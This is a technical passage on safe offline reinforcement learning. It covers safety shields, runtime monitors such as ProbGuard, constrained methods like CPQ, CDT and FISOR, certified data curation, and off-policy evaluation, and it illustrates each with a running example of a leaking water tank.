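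A shield learned this way can prevent accidents only after some have occurred in training. In Tappler and colleagues' zigzag mazes, where a robot crosses slippery ground beside pits, the robots kept falling into pits early in training. In a mid-sized maze, shielded robots began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded ones took about twice as long. In another type of maze, where the pits were farther from the best routes, the shield made almost no difference. A few thousand falls do no harm in a simulated maze, but even a few floods would be unacceptable when training a shield for a plant.

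### Giving unseen transitions some probability

Instead of treating an unseen outcome as impossible or certain, a model can give it a small probability. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, do this to monitor software agents, household robots and self-driving cars. They group the system's situations into abstract states and learn a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state but doesn't represent actions separately. An expert specifies which transitions are valid, meaning that nothing about the system rules them out. The model then adds one imaginary record to each valid transition:

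P(s′|s) = (n(s,s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k)

Here n(s,s′) is the number of recorded transitions from s to s′, n(s) is the total number out of s, and k is the number of valid next states. From high, the tank can go to normal, stay high or overflow, so k = 3. The recorded overflow rate of 1 in 120 becomes 2 in 123, or 1.6%. The correction is larger when there are fewer data. If the tank had been high only four times, with no overflow, the estimate would be 1 in 7, or 14%.

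While the system runs, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the system will stay safe from its current state onward. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard raises an alarm, halts the system or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The table shows results for a simulated household agent controlled by a language model.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
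|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at a threshold of 0.9 prevented most accidents, mainly because it also stopped the agent from doing most of its work. The warning was a better compromise because the agent could look for another way to do the task, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

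In seven driving scenarios, a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 warned before every violation and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest is too late to help. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in all the safe scenarios.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues left the imaginary records out of the driving experiments, so those experiments don't test them. Cars stay in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, and a formal guarantee with the imaginary records would have required an impractical number of traces. Even for the household agent, the guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces, and the researchers used 30 per task.

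ProbGuard also learns how the monitored system usually behaves. If a new controller filled the tank at high levels more often than the old one did, the transition probabilities learned under the old controller would understate the risk. A shield for a new controller therefore needs a separate estimate for each action.

### Putting a margin around each probability

Galesloot and colleagues build such a shield from a fixed log. They start with an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The width of the range depends on the number of records, n, of the state-action pair. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

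η = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

on either side of the estimate, where δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the range.

The engineer then lists the unsafe states and the target states. The requirement is to reach a target before entering an unsafe state, which researchers call a reach-avoid specification. An algorithm assigns 1 to target states and 0 to unsafe ones, and solves these equations for the others:

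Q(s,a) = lowest possible value of Σ T(s′|s,a) × V(s′), with every T(s′|s,a) inside its range

V(s) = highest Q(s,a) over all actions

Q(s,a) is the probability of meeting the requirement if the controller takes action a in state s and the safest available actions after that, assuming the plant is as unfavourable as the ranges allow. The shield permits the action if Q(s,a) is greater than 1 − θ, where θ is the highest acceptable risk.

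Looking just one step ahead, with δ = 0.05 and θ = 0.2, the tank's shield does the following at high:

| Action | Records | Overflow rate in the log | Margin | Worst-case risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | permitted |
| Hold | 20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | blocked |
| Fill | 0 | unknown | whole range | 1 | blocked |

The shield removes holding at high, which SPIBB with N = 50 would keep. The Hoeffding margin is rather wide, but the shield would also remove this action under the narrower interval given earlier for one overflow in 20, because that interval also extends to 25%.

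The full calculation includes later steps. If the target is a normal level, a tank that survives a hold still has to drain, so the worst-case chance of success after a hold is about 0.65 × 0.86 = 0.56, and the risk is 0.44. The full method also divides δ among all the transitions, so that all the ranges are correct simultaneously with the chosen confidence. If each of the tank's nine pairs has two possible outcomes, the margin for draining rises to 0.18, and draining only just passes.

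Galesloot and colleagues centre each range on a slightly different estimate, which has an effect similar to ProbGuard's imaginary records. They note that other statistical methods could give narrower ranges.

### Combining the shield with SPIBB

The combined method first removes the blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. It then runs SPIBB with this shielded policy in place of the old one. At the high level, draining is the only action left, so the new controller always drains. At the other levels, SPIBB improves the policy as before, using only permitted actions.

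The shield relies on the engineer knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely those transitions are. Knowing the possible transitions matters most for actions with no records. If the engineer lists a flood as a possible result of filling at high, the worst-case risk is 1 and the shield blocks the fill. If the engineer leaves the flood out, the shield calculates no risk and permits the fill, even though there are no records of it.

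The equal division can then put an unseen action into the controller. Suppose the engineer leaves the flood out, believing that the tank is in Plant A. The shield blocks holding at high and divides that action's probability of 1/6 equally between draining and filling. The logs contain no records of filling at high, so SPIBB copies its probability from the shielded policy, and the new controller fills a high tank 8% of the time. This is harmless in Plant A, but if the engineer has confused the two plants, it soon floods the room. Dividing the probability only among actions with enough records would avoid this.

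The guarantee applies to each action separately. With high probability, every permitted action has a risk of at most θ if the controller takes the safest actions afterwards. But the controller maximises reward, so it may take another risk at the next step. If a permitted action has a 10% chance of causing an accident each time, a controller that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risks to keep the calculation manageable. Anyone who needs a limit for a whole shift or year would have to calculate it separately.

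### How well the combined method worked

Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded and unshielded methods on four simulated tasks:

- Random MDPs, in which the controller has to reach a goal and avoid traps.
- Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but must not go over.
- Frozen Lake, in which the controller crosses a slippery grid with holes in it.
- A simplified Pacman with two ghosts and about 118,000 states.

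Over 1,000 runs of each experiment, the shielded methods did better with little data, both in average score and in the average of the ten worst runs. The difference was usually larger in the worst runs, and in Pacman the worst shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, shielded and unshielded methods generally reached similar scores. The shield also helped a second method, DUIPI, which lowers the value of actions with uncertain results.

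On Frozen Lake, shielded controllers trained on small datasets avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. Unshielded controllers also failed to reach it and took unsafe actions, so the shield's caution didn't reduce success there.

These are good results for small datasets, but the comparison favours the shield in two ways. First, the shielded methods had the unsafe states and the possible transitions as inputs, and the unshielded ones didn't, so some of the gain may come from that information rather than from how the shield uses the log. Second, the old policies chose actions at random half the time in three of the tasks and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken. The logs therefore contained many bad actions for the shield to remove, and a much wider variety of actions than a competent plant operator's log would.

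Galesloot and colleagues judged safety mainly from the scores. In these tasks only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a negative score shows that a controller sometimes enters them. A controller with a positive score may enter them too, since rewards from good runs can offset the penalties.

In some tasks, the shielded version of the old policy got worse as the dataset grew, because more data narrowed the ranges and more actions passed the fixed threshold θ. In the tank example, if the overflow rate for holding at high stayed at 5%, the shield would begin to permit holding after 82 records, when the worst-case risk fell below 20%. If a 5% risk of overflow is unacceptable, θ was too high from the start, and the shield had blocked holding only because there were too few records.

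A lower θ requires far more data. With the simple one-step margin, an action with no recorded accidents needs 47 records to pass at θ = 0.2, and about 18,400 at θ = 0.01. The Pacman task used 0.01, and few of its state-action pairs can have had that many records. In many of its states, probably no action passed unless the list of possible transitions ruled out the danger.

### When no action passes

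The theory assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. When a state has none, Galesloot and colleagues allow the action with the lowest worst-case risk, along with any others whose risk is within a small distance κ of it. With θ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, no action passes for the high tank. Draining has the lowest worst-case risk, at 0.14. Holding has a risk of 0.35, which is more than κ above that, so the controller drains.

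The same rule can choose badly when the safest action is also the rarest. Suppose the log contained only five drains at high, none of them followed by an overflow. With a margin of 0.61, the worst-case risk of draining would also be 0.61, while that of holding would still be 0.35. The shield would choose holding because the log contains more records of it, even though holding is the only one of the two actions known to have caused an overflow.

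Tappler and colleagues' relative threshold always permits at least one action because it compares each action with the safest one available. This keeps the controller running, but the safety standard falls as the situation gets worse. If the safest action has only a 60% chance of avoiding an accident, the shield also permits any other with at least a 57% chance. Waga and colleagues found that safe padding, an earlier method they used for comparison, often had no safe action to offer because it counts a state as safe only if every action there is safe. When that happened, the learner explored as if it had no shield.

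None of these rules guarantees safety in a state where no action passes, so an engineer should choose a fallback in advance. Returning control to the old controller is reasonable where it has a long, good record, but in the tank's high state it would sometimes hold. Halting is no better, because a halted controller neither fills nor drains, which is the same as holding. A sensible fallback in the high state would be to drain and call an operator, even if the log has too few drains for the shield to approve draining.

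## Is a controller that stays close to its data safe?

Lim and colleagues pointed out that staying close to a log doesn't make a controller safe if the log contains unsafe behaviour. For example, a controller limited to the tank's logged actions can still hold at high.

### Familiar actions in an unsafe order

A controller learned from a log without accidents can still produce an unsafe sequence. Suppose the tank's inlet leaks, so that two holds in a row at high are harmless but a third always causes an overflow. The operators know this and always drain after two holds. Their 100 traces contain 100 drains and 20 holds at high, as before, but no overflow.

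A new controller that observes only the level and copies these frequencies holds with probability 1/6 at every high reading. Unlike the operators, it doesn't count its holds, so it holds three times in a row after about one fill in 216, causing about 46 overflows in 10,000 fills. A ban on unseen actions wouldn't block the third hold, because every action the controller takes is in the log, in the same state and with the same frequency.

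### Costs and budgets

To tell a learner which logged behaviour is unacceptable, engineers can record harm separately from reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s,a) to the usual rewards, and a budget κ for the total cost of a run. The goal is to

maximise the average total reward, subject to: average total cost ≤ κ

For the tank, each fill might earn a reward of 0.1, and each minute above 95% full might add a cost of 1. Because costs are counted separately from rewards, a large production bonus can't justify going over the cost budget, as it could if an accident were just a negative reward.

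But the budget applies to an average. With a budget of 10 minutes a day, a controller that spends no time above the mark on nine days and 100 minutes above it on the tenth is within budget. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) call this kind of limit a soft constraint and argue that it is unacceptable for safety-critical industrial uses. They prefer a hard constraint, which allows no violation at any step.

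Many methods turn a soft constraint into a penalty. They maximise reward − λ × (cost − κ), where κ is the cost budget, raising λ when the estimated cost is over budget and lowering it when it is under. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this often fails offline. If a method overestimates every policy's reward by 3, it still ranks the policies correctly. But if it underestimates cost by 3 and the budget is 10, it will accept a policy whose true cost is 12.

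### Four ways to use recorded costs

CPQ, CDT, COptiDICE and FISOR all need a log that gives the cost or the size of the violation at every step.

CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning), which Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) introduced in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learns one value for future reward, Q_r, and another for future cost, Q_c. A separate network flags actions that don't resemble the logged ones, and training pushes their Q_c above the budget. The reward update then ignores the future value of any action that is over budget:

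target for Q_r(s,a) = r + γ × 1[Q_c(s′,a′) ≤ κ] × Q_r(s′,a′)

In the original tank log, if an overflow costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, the recorded overflow makes the cost of holding when the level is high at least 0.05, which is over budget. Filling at that level also counts as over budget because it does not appear in the log. CPQ therefore values both actions at zero and chooses draining if its value is positive. As in Safe-Support Q-Learning, zero is a cautious value only if rewards are never negative, which CPQ assumes.

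*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) instead gives every logged state-action pair a weight, equal to how often the new policy would visit the pair divided by how often it occurs in the log. The weights must describe a policy that the plant could follow. The method maximises the weighted reward, minus a penalty for straying from the log, while keeping the weighted cost within the limit. It then copies the logged actions according to their weights. For the tank, filling at high has no records to weight, so a weight of zero on holding at high would leave only draining.

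Because the cost estimate may be too low, COptiDICE reweights the log a second time, by a limited amount, to make the policy's estimated cost as high as possible. This higher estimate must stay within the cost limit. Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random problems with a limit of 0.1. When the logging policy's cost was 0.09, staying close to the log helped other methods stay within the limit. When it was 0.11, those methods, including a version of SPIBB adapted to costs, exceeded the limit badly. Only COptiDICE with the higher cost estimate generally met the limit, but its reward was lower when data were scarce.

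The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts the next logged action from recent states, recent actions, and two targets: the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. It doesn't estimate values. An operator might start it with a reward target of 80 and a cost target of 10. After each step, the software subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets. Because the targets are inputs, the operator can change the cost target without retraining. *CORMA* (2026) is a more recent method for handling several constraints at once.

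The reward and cost targets can conflict, for instance if no logged run earned a reward of 80 at a cost of 10. Liu and colleagues therefore add copies of the best run within the cost target, relabelled with the impossible pair of targets, so that the model learns to give up reward before safety. Without these copies, the average cost on five robot tasks rose from 72% of the budget to 154%. But the cost target is only an input to the network, and nothing blocks a costly action once the budget is used up.

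FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, aims for a hard constraint. It uses a function h(s) that is positive when a state breaks the safety rule, and estimates the worst violation that lies ahead if the controller does its best to avoid one:

V_h(s) = minimum over policies of the maximum of h over all later steps

The maximum includes the current state. If V_h(s) ≤ 0, some policy can stay safe from s onwards, and FISOR maximises reward among the actions that preserve this. If V_h(s) > 0, a violation is unavoidable, so FISOR ignores reward and minimises the violation. It learns these values from logged actions only, with an uneven weighting like that in implicit Q-learning, but favouring low values.

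FISOR can catch unsafe sequences. Suppose h is the tank's level minus 95, and the leak adds two percentage points per hold. At 90%, the controller can hold and still drain the tank in time. At 94%, another hold would raise the level to 96%, where h is 1, a violation, so FISOR rules it out. FISOR needs the exact level to do this, not just "high".

Random outcomes are a bigger problem, because the training averages over recorded next states. Suppose holding at 90% leaves the level unchanged 95% of the time and raises it to 100% the other 5%. The average is 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 5 = −4.5, so holding counts as safe even though it causes an overflow one time in 20. The promise of zero violations is more credible for plants that respond the same way every time.

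### Results on the standard benchmark

Most comparisons use DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. Some involve driving or robots with speed limits. In others, a simple agent must reach a goal while avoiding hazards (*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, 2024). To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained many controllers with different limits on safety violations, then removed near-duplicate runs. The logs therefore contain many more violations than a competent operator's records would.

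A policy counts as safe on DSRL if its average cost is within the budget. The standard budgets range from 10 to 80 per run, according to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When each violating step costs 1, a policy that counts as safe may break the rule dozens of times in a run.

On the SafetyGymnasium tasks reported in the 2023 paper, a policy that copied all the trajectories had an average cost of 2.30 times the budget. A policy that copied only the trajectories within budget had a cost of 0.60 times the budget, but its reward score was 0.27 instead of 0.34. Both policies stayed close to their data, so the difference came from which trajectories they copied.

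*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, October 2025) presents O3SRL, a method that adjusts the weight λ on cost during training. It uses the current λ to combine reward and cost into one number, trains an ordinary offline learning method on that number for ten updates, and then chooses λ again from five values between 0 and 5. It favours values that make the current policy score worst, so it favours high values when the policy exceeds its cost limit. This avoids estimating each policy's cost separately, which is a common source of error.

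Chemingui and colleagues used a strict budget of 5. Haroon and Fleming tested some of the same methods on 15 other tasks, with budgets of 20 or 25, in *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026). The table shows the number of tasks on which each method stayed within budget.

| Method | 8 tasks, budget 5 | 15 tasks, budget 20 or 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only runs within budget | 1 | 12 |
| CPQ | 5 | 4 |
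| COptiDICE | 1 | 2 |
| CDT | 2 | 5 |
| FISOR | 6 | – |
| O3SRL | 8 | – |
| Certified safety curation | – | 12 |

No method in the table has a good record on both sets, and the two strongest methods on the first set are missing from the second. O3SRL also went over budget in one training run, despite its perfect score. On a task with a simulated drone, its cost averaged 0.68 times the budget over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have had a cost of about twice the budget and the other two almost none.

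### Certifying the training data

Certified safety curation is for cases where nobody can write a reliable cost function for every step. It needs two simpler judgments, namely which of two short clips is safer, and whether a whole run went over budget. It has five steps:

1. Train a network to give each state a value, so that the safer clip in each pair tends to have the higher total.
2. Score each trajectory by the average value of its states.
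3. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the log, and ask for a yes/no label on whether each went over budget.
4. Take the top 15% of trajectories by score, and use the labels to test whether more than 25% of them could be unsafe. If the test passes, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last selection that passed.
5. Train a policy to copy the selected trajectories.

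About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15%. If a quarter of that group were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe trajectories about 9.8% of the time, and five or fewer about 20% of the time. Haroon and Fleming accept a 10% risk of error, so the first test passes only if the sample contains four or fewer unsafe trajectories.

With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee is

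P(the procedure issues a certificate and more than α of the selection is unsafe) ≤ δ

This holds even if the scores are poor, because the random labels are an independent check on the selection. Poor scores only make certificates rarer. When the first test fails, the procedure certifies nothing and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. If more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe at every threshold, extra labels won't raise the chance of a certificate above 10%.

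The 10% limits the chance that the whole procedure issues a wrong certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. For a simulated ant robot, fewer than 1% of repeated draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the predicted certification rate was 23%, so the guarantee alone would allow up to 43% of certificates to be wrong (0.1/0.23). Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting the estimated certification rate with the certificate, which makes this risk visible.

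### From safe data to a safe policy

The resulting policies met the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, but the procedure certified the data for only four of those. On the other eight, the policy copied selected data that the procedure had not certified. This gap arises partly because the yes/no label marks a run with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25, though copying such a run may do little harm.

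The certificate covers the training set, not the policy. For a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well below 25%, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained to copy only trajectories that were truly within budget failed on three tasks, because they made mistakes and then reached states that those trajectories seldom visited.

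A policy that meets the budget on average can still exceed it in individual runs. Haroon and Fleming ran the policies in the simulators and estimated that a run had a 22% chance of exceeding its budget, compared with 63% for policies that copied all the data. Some policies were also safe mainly because they did very little. On one button-pressing task, the policy's reward was −0.10, compared with 7.45 for copying all the data.

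The selected data can help other learners too. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on three certified selections for each of the four certified tasks, and all 36 training runs met the budget. Three of these selections were more than 25% unsafe, so the result doesn't depend on every certificate being right. On the two navigation tasks, CDT had previously exceeded the budget by nearly 50%, and lowering its cost target hadn't fixed this. Retraining on the selected data did, but CDT's reward on these tasks fell by more than 70%.

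These results show that a few labels can be very useful in a simulator, but all the labels came from the benchmark's own cost function, so nobody knows how well the method works with human labels. A limit of 25% is also very loose for a plant. If one run in 100 ended in an accident, the entire log would satisfy it. Certifying a limit of 1% would take about 230 labelled runs within the top 15%, all of them safe, which means labelling roughly 1,500 runs in total.

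### Single steps or whole trajectories

Instead of selecting whole trajectories, a learner could keep them all and give more weight to the safer actions, much as implicit Q-learning does with rewards. Haroon and Fleming tested this on nine tasks, using the exact cost of every step so that bad scores could not explain any failure. The policies met the budget of 20 on only two tasks, and their average cost was 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant. Copying the trajectories that were truly within budget succeeded on eight of the nine tasks.

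A proof about a simple corridor shows how a controller that stays close to its data can still be unsafe. At each of T steps, the controller takes either a safe action or a risky one, and the state records only the step number. Suppose 20% of the logged trajectories are safe throughout, and in the rest each action is safe with probability 0.7. Then 76% of the logged actions at each step are safe. A policy that imitates all the trajectories takes the safe action with probability 0.76 at each step, so it gets through ten steps safely with probability 0.76^10, or about 6%.

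Giving safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones raises the chance of a safe action to 98.4% per step. The chance of staying safe is then 86% over ten steps, but only 21% over 100. A 99% chance of 100 safe steps would require a weight of about 3,100, and a longer corridor would require more. If the learner instead selects the trajectories that were safe throughout, it copies only safe actions, and the corridor's length doesn't matter.

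The proof applies to limited weights, not to every method that judges single actions. For example, a shield that blocked the risky action at each step would also make the corridor safe. In the experiments, much sharper weights did work on one navigation task. They lowered the cost to 16.4, within the budget of 25, and earned a higher reward than copying selected trajectories. On two others, no setting Haroon and Fleming tried kept the cost within budget.

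Cutting trajectories into pieces doesn't work well either. A policy that copied all the safe segments, using full labels, met the budget on only two of the 15 tasks, probably because avoiding a hazard takes several coordinated steps. Xu and colleagues argue against discarding unsafe runs because their useful parts, which a learner could combine into something better, are lost too. Many of the safe policies earned low rewards, which suggests that useful parts were lost.

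Keeping whole trajectories doesn't solve the leaking-tank problem. All 100 of the operators' traces are safe, so the filter could keep every one, but a copy that observes only the level would still hold three times in a row after one in 216 fills. The new controller also needs the information the operators used, either as a count of holds in the state or, as in CDT, as a record of its recent actions.

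## What can tests on logged data justify?

A copy of the leaking tank's operators that observes only the level would pass an obvious test. On traces kept out of training, it holds and drains at high as often as the operators did, yet it overflows the tank after about one fill in 216. Whether such a test is relevant to safety depends on which claim the engineer wants to support:

- The model reproduces the log.
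- The old controller rarely meets anything new.
- The new controller will be safe.

### Replaying held-out traces

To check that a model reproduces the log, engineers replay held-out data and count how often the model's predictions match. The score depends on how they choose that data. If they pick single readings at random from a log with one reading per second, nearly every test reading has a neighbour in the training data, so a model that had memorised the training data would score well. Holding out whole traces avoids this. Cho and colleagues trained on 80% of their traces and tested on the other 20%, and five random splits gave machines with the same number of states. But a random split puts every season and crew in both parts, so it doesn't test the model on a new season or crew.

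Splitting by time is closer to how people will use the model. Engineers can train on January to September and test on October to December. If the drain slowly clogged during the year, the errors will grow in the later months. A random split would hide this by mixing data from the whole year into both parts.

Engineers can also hold out a whole operating mode, such as start-up or the night shift, for testing. Some of Cho and colleagues' logs came from customer-service agents running on four different language models. Features learned from one model's runs ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 88% of the time for that same model, but only 79% of the time for another model. A random split of the combined logs would have hidden this drop.

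It also matters whether a feedback controller was running. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) warns that models fitted to industrial data recorded under feedback can get the sign of an effect wrong. For example, the tank's operators drain it when the level is high, so a crude model might predict that draining raises the level. Held-out traces from the same operators contain the same correlation, so they would seem to confirm this wrong prediction.

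A new controller changes the data again. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where data recorded under the initial controllers were poorly suited to building a model for the eventual one. The old data contained little information about the frequencies that mattered most to the new controller, and no way of splitting them would have added it. A model can also get a perfect replay score despite errors in branches that never ran, as Chang and Khan found with their probes.

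### How often does the old controller meet something new?

The Good–Turing estimate answers this question from the log alone. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

Suppose engineers record the tank's level to the nearest percent, and 12 state-action pairs occur exactly once in 1,000 decisions. Take one decision out of the log and check whether its pair occurs among the other 999. It is missing only if the decision was one of those 12. Repeating this for every decision gives the estimated chance that the next one will be new:

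pairs seen once / observations = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

If decisions are independent and a pair has probability p, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n decisions is np(1−p)^(n−1). Summing this over all pairs and dividing by n gives the estimate's average value, Σ p(1−p)^(n−1). The average chance that the next decision is new is Σ p(1−p)^n. Each term in this second sum is smaller by a factor of 1−p, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than 1/n.

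In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) use the formula to decide when software is ready for release. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. When they simulated 25 reports of 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance of meeting a new defect averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples.

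The estimate is zero if no pair occurs exactly once. In the original three-level tank log, the rarest recorded pair occurs 20 times, so the estimate is zero even though filling at high and draining at low are untried. The estimate also ignores severity, so a new pair that floods the room counts the same as a harmless one.

The estimate's meaning depends on who or what produced the data. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that test software with automatically generated inputs. When a fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate bounds the chance that its next input will expose one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this is a poor guide to what users will encounter, because users choose different inputs. Similarly, the tank's 1.2% applies only to the logging policy. A new policy that always fills the tank when the level is high would take an unlogged action in 12%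 of its decisions, even if the mix of levels stayed the same.

Dependence between steps also distorts the estimate. If the level stays at 93% for three readings, the log contains three records of "hold at 93%", so the pair doesn't count as seen once even though the controller reached it only once. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) gives an extreme example of a process that usually stays in its current state and jumps to a random one with a small probability p. If there are enough states, the unvisited ones have at least 75% of the long-run probability, while the Good–Turing estimate averages at most p.

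Their remedy is to remove a whole window of neighbouring steps along with each decision, then check whether the pair occurs anywhere else. Suppose that, besides the 12 pairs seen once, another 30 pairs each occur three times, with all three occurrences in the same minute. With a window longer than a minute, those 90 records also count as new, and the estimate rises from 1.2% to 10.2%. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025), in *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, extend the method to a broader class of processes, provided that dependence between steps fades quickly. A leak that lasts for months would be a problem for any practical window.

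### Testing a new policy without running it

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's score from traces produced by the old one. The standard method extends inverse propensity scoring, which reweights logged decisions, to whole traces. Each trace gets an importance weight, which is the product of one ratio per decision:

weight = π_new(a₀|s₀)/π_old(a₀|s₀) × π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × …

The estimated score is the average of weight times score over all traces.

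Consider single decisions at high, and a new policy that holds only 5% of the time:

| Action | Records | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 100 | 83.3% | 95% | 1.14 |
| Hold | 20 | 16.7% | 5% | 0.30 |

The only overflow followed a hold, so it counts as 0.3 of an accident. The new policy's estimated risk is 0.3/120, or 0.25% per decision, compared with 0.83% for the old one.

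Another policy drains half the time and fills the other half. The weight for filling would be 50% divided by zero, which is undefined, but the software gives no error message. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) note in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that the division is never performed, because the log contains no decision to fill. Drains get a weight of 0.6 and holds get zero, so the overflow doesn't count and the estimated accident rate is zero.

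Scoring safe decisions instead of accidents reveals the same gap. The estimated share of safe decisions is 100 × 0.6/120 = 50%, which counts the untested half as failures. Thomas and colleagues prove that if scores are never negative, missing traces can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound on the score stays valid. When accidents are scored instead, the same omission makes the risk look too low.

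Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of traces can also undo this protection. Engineers often do this to reduce variance, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) did in its experiments. For the policy that drains or fills, it gives 60/60, or 100% safe. Engineers should therefore check that the average weight is close to 1. Here it is 0.5 because the log covers only half of the policy's decisions.

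Restricting the new policy to logged actions therefore makes this test possible. If the new policy takes only actions that the old policy sometimes took in the same state, every weight is defined. This is a good reason for the restriction even if the untried actions are harmless. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluation needs data only for the states and actions the new policy reaches, so engineers don't need records of filling at high to test a policy that always drains there.

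Importance weights also require the old policy's probabilities, which operators don't write down. Engineers can estimate them from counts, as in the table. *Bootstrapping with Models* suggests instead drawing many random samples of the logged traces, building a plant model from each, and using the spread of the policy's scores as a confidence interval. But none of those samples would contain a fill at high, so the interval would leave out the uncertainty about that action.

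### Confidence over many decisions

A policy's good average estimate could be luck. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a common rule, which is to choose the candidate policy with the highest lower confidence bound and keep the old policy if no candidate's bound beats the old policy's score. The test traces have to be separate from the training traces. Engineers also have to allow for the number of candidates, because if they test 20 policies at 95% confidence and none is better than the old one, about one may still pass by chance.

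The bounds become very wide over long runs because the weights multiply. A policy that always drains at high has a weight of 1.2 per drain, so a matching trace has a weight of about 38 after 20 visits to high and about 83 million after 100. Only one trace in 83 million would contain a drain at all 100 visits, so the log almost certainly has none. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) call this the curse of horizon. If no single decision's weight exceeds C, their bound on the error over H decisions is proportional to √(C^H/n).

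Thomas and colleagues tested several confidence bounds on 100,000 simulated runs of a car trying to climb a hill, with 20 decisions per run. The true score had to lie between 0 and 1, and the weighted average was 0.191. Four methods gave these 95% lower bounds:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 |
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

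The last two bounds depend on the largest weighted score that could occur, which is about 2.5 billion, but the largest in the data was 316. Thomas and colleagues cap the weighted scores instead. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. If the scores were accident costs, capping them would again make the risk look too low.

Even this method needs a lot of data. In a simulator based on a company's website, Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million traces to show with 95% confidence that a new advertising policy was better than the old one. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. A tank filled 100 times a day would take about 55 years to produce 2 million traces.

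Jiang and Xie explain that methods that estimate values state by state can avoid the multiplying weights, because different sequences of actions pass through the same states. But the recorded state must then contain everything that matters, and the level alone isn't enough for the leaking tank.

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) gives a severe example of this problem. A robot moves through one of two corridors that look identical to the learner. At each step it either continues or passes through a gate that puts it in a particular corridor. The learner doesn't know where the first "continue" leads, and passing through any later gate erases the evidence. The logging policy gives every action a probability of at least one in six, but its choices depend on which gates the robot has already used.

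The new policy being evaluated always continues, so only runs without a gate are informative. For runs of four steps, 43 logged runs are enough to get the answer right 90% of the time. For 24 steps, the best possible method needs 143,982 runs, because only about one in 22,000 is informative. If the new policy collects the data, seven runs are enough at any length. Jajoo designed this as a worst case, but a tank log has a similar problem if the operators rarely hold twice in a row and the new policy would hold ten times in a row.

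### When operators know more than the log

Even with plenty of records, estimates from a log can be wrong if operators used information that nobody recorded. If they held at high only when they could hear that the inlet pump was off, the estimated overflow risk for a policy that always holds would still be 5%, which is too low. The average weight would be exactly 1, so it wouldn't reveal the error. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that in such cases the log alone generally can't reveal an action's effect.

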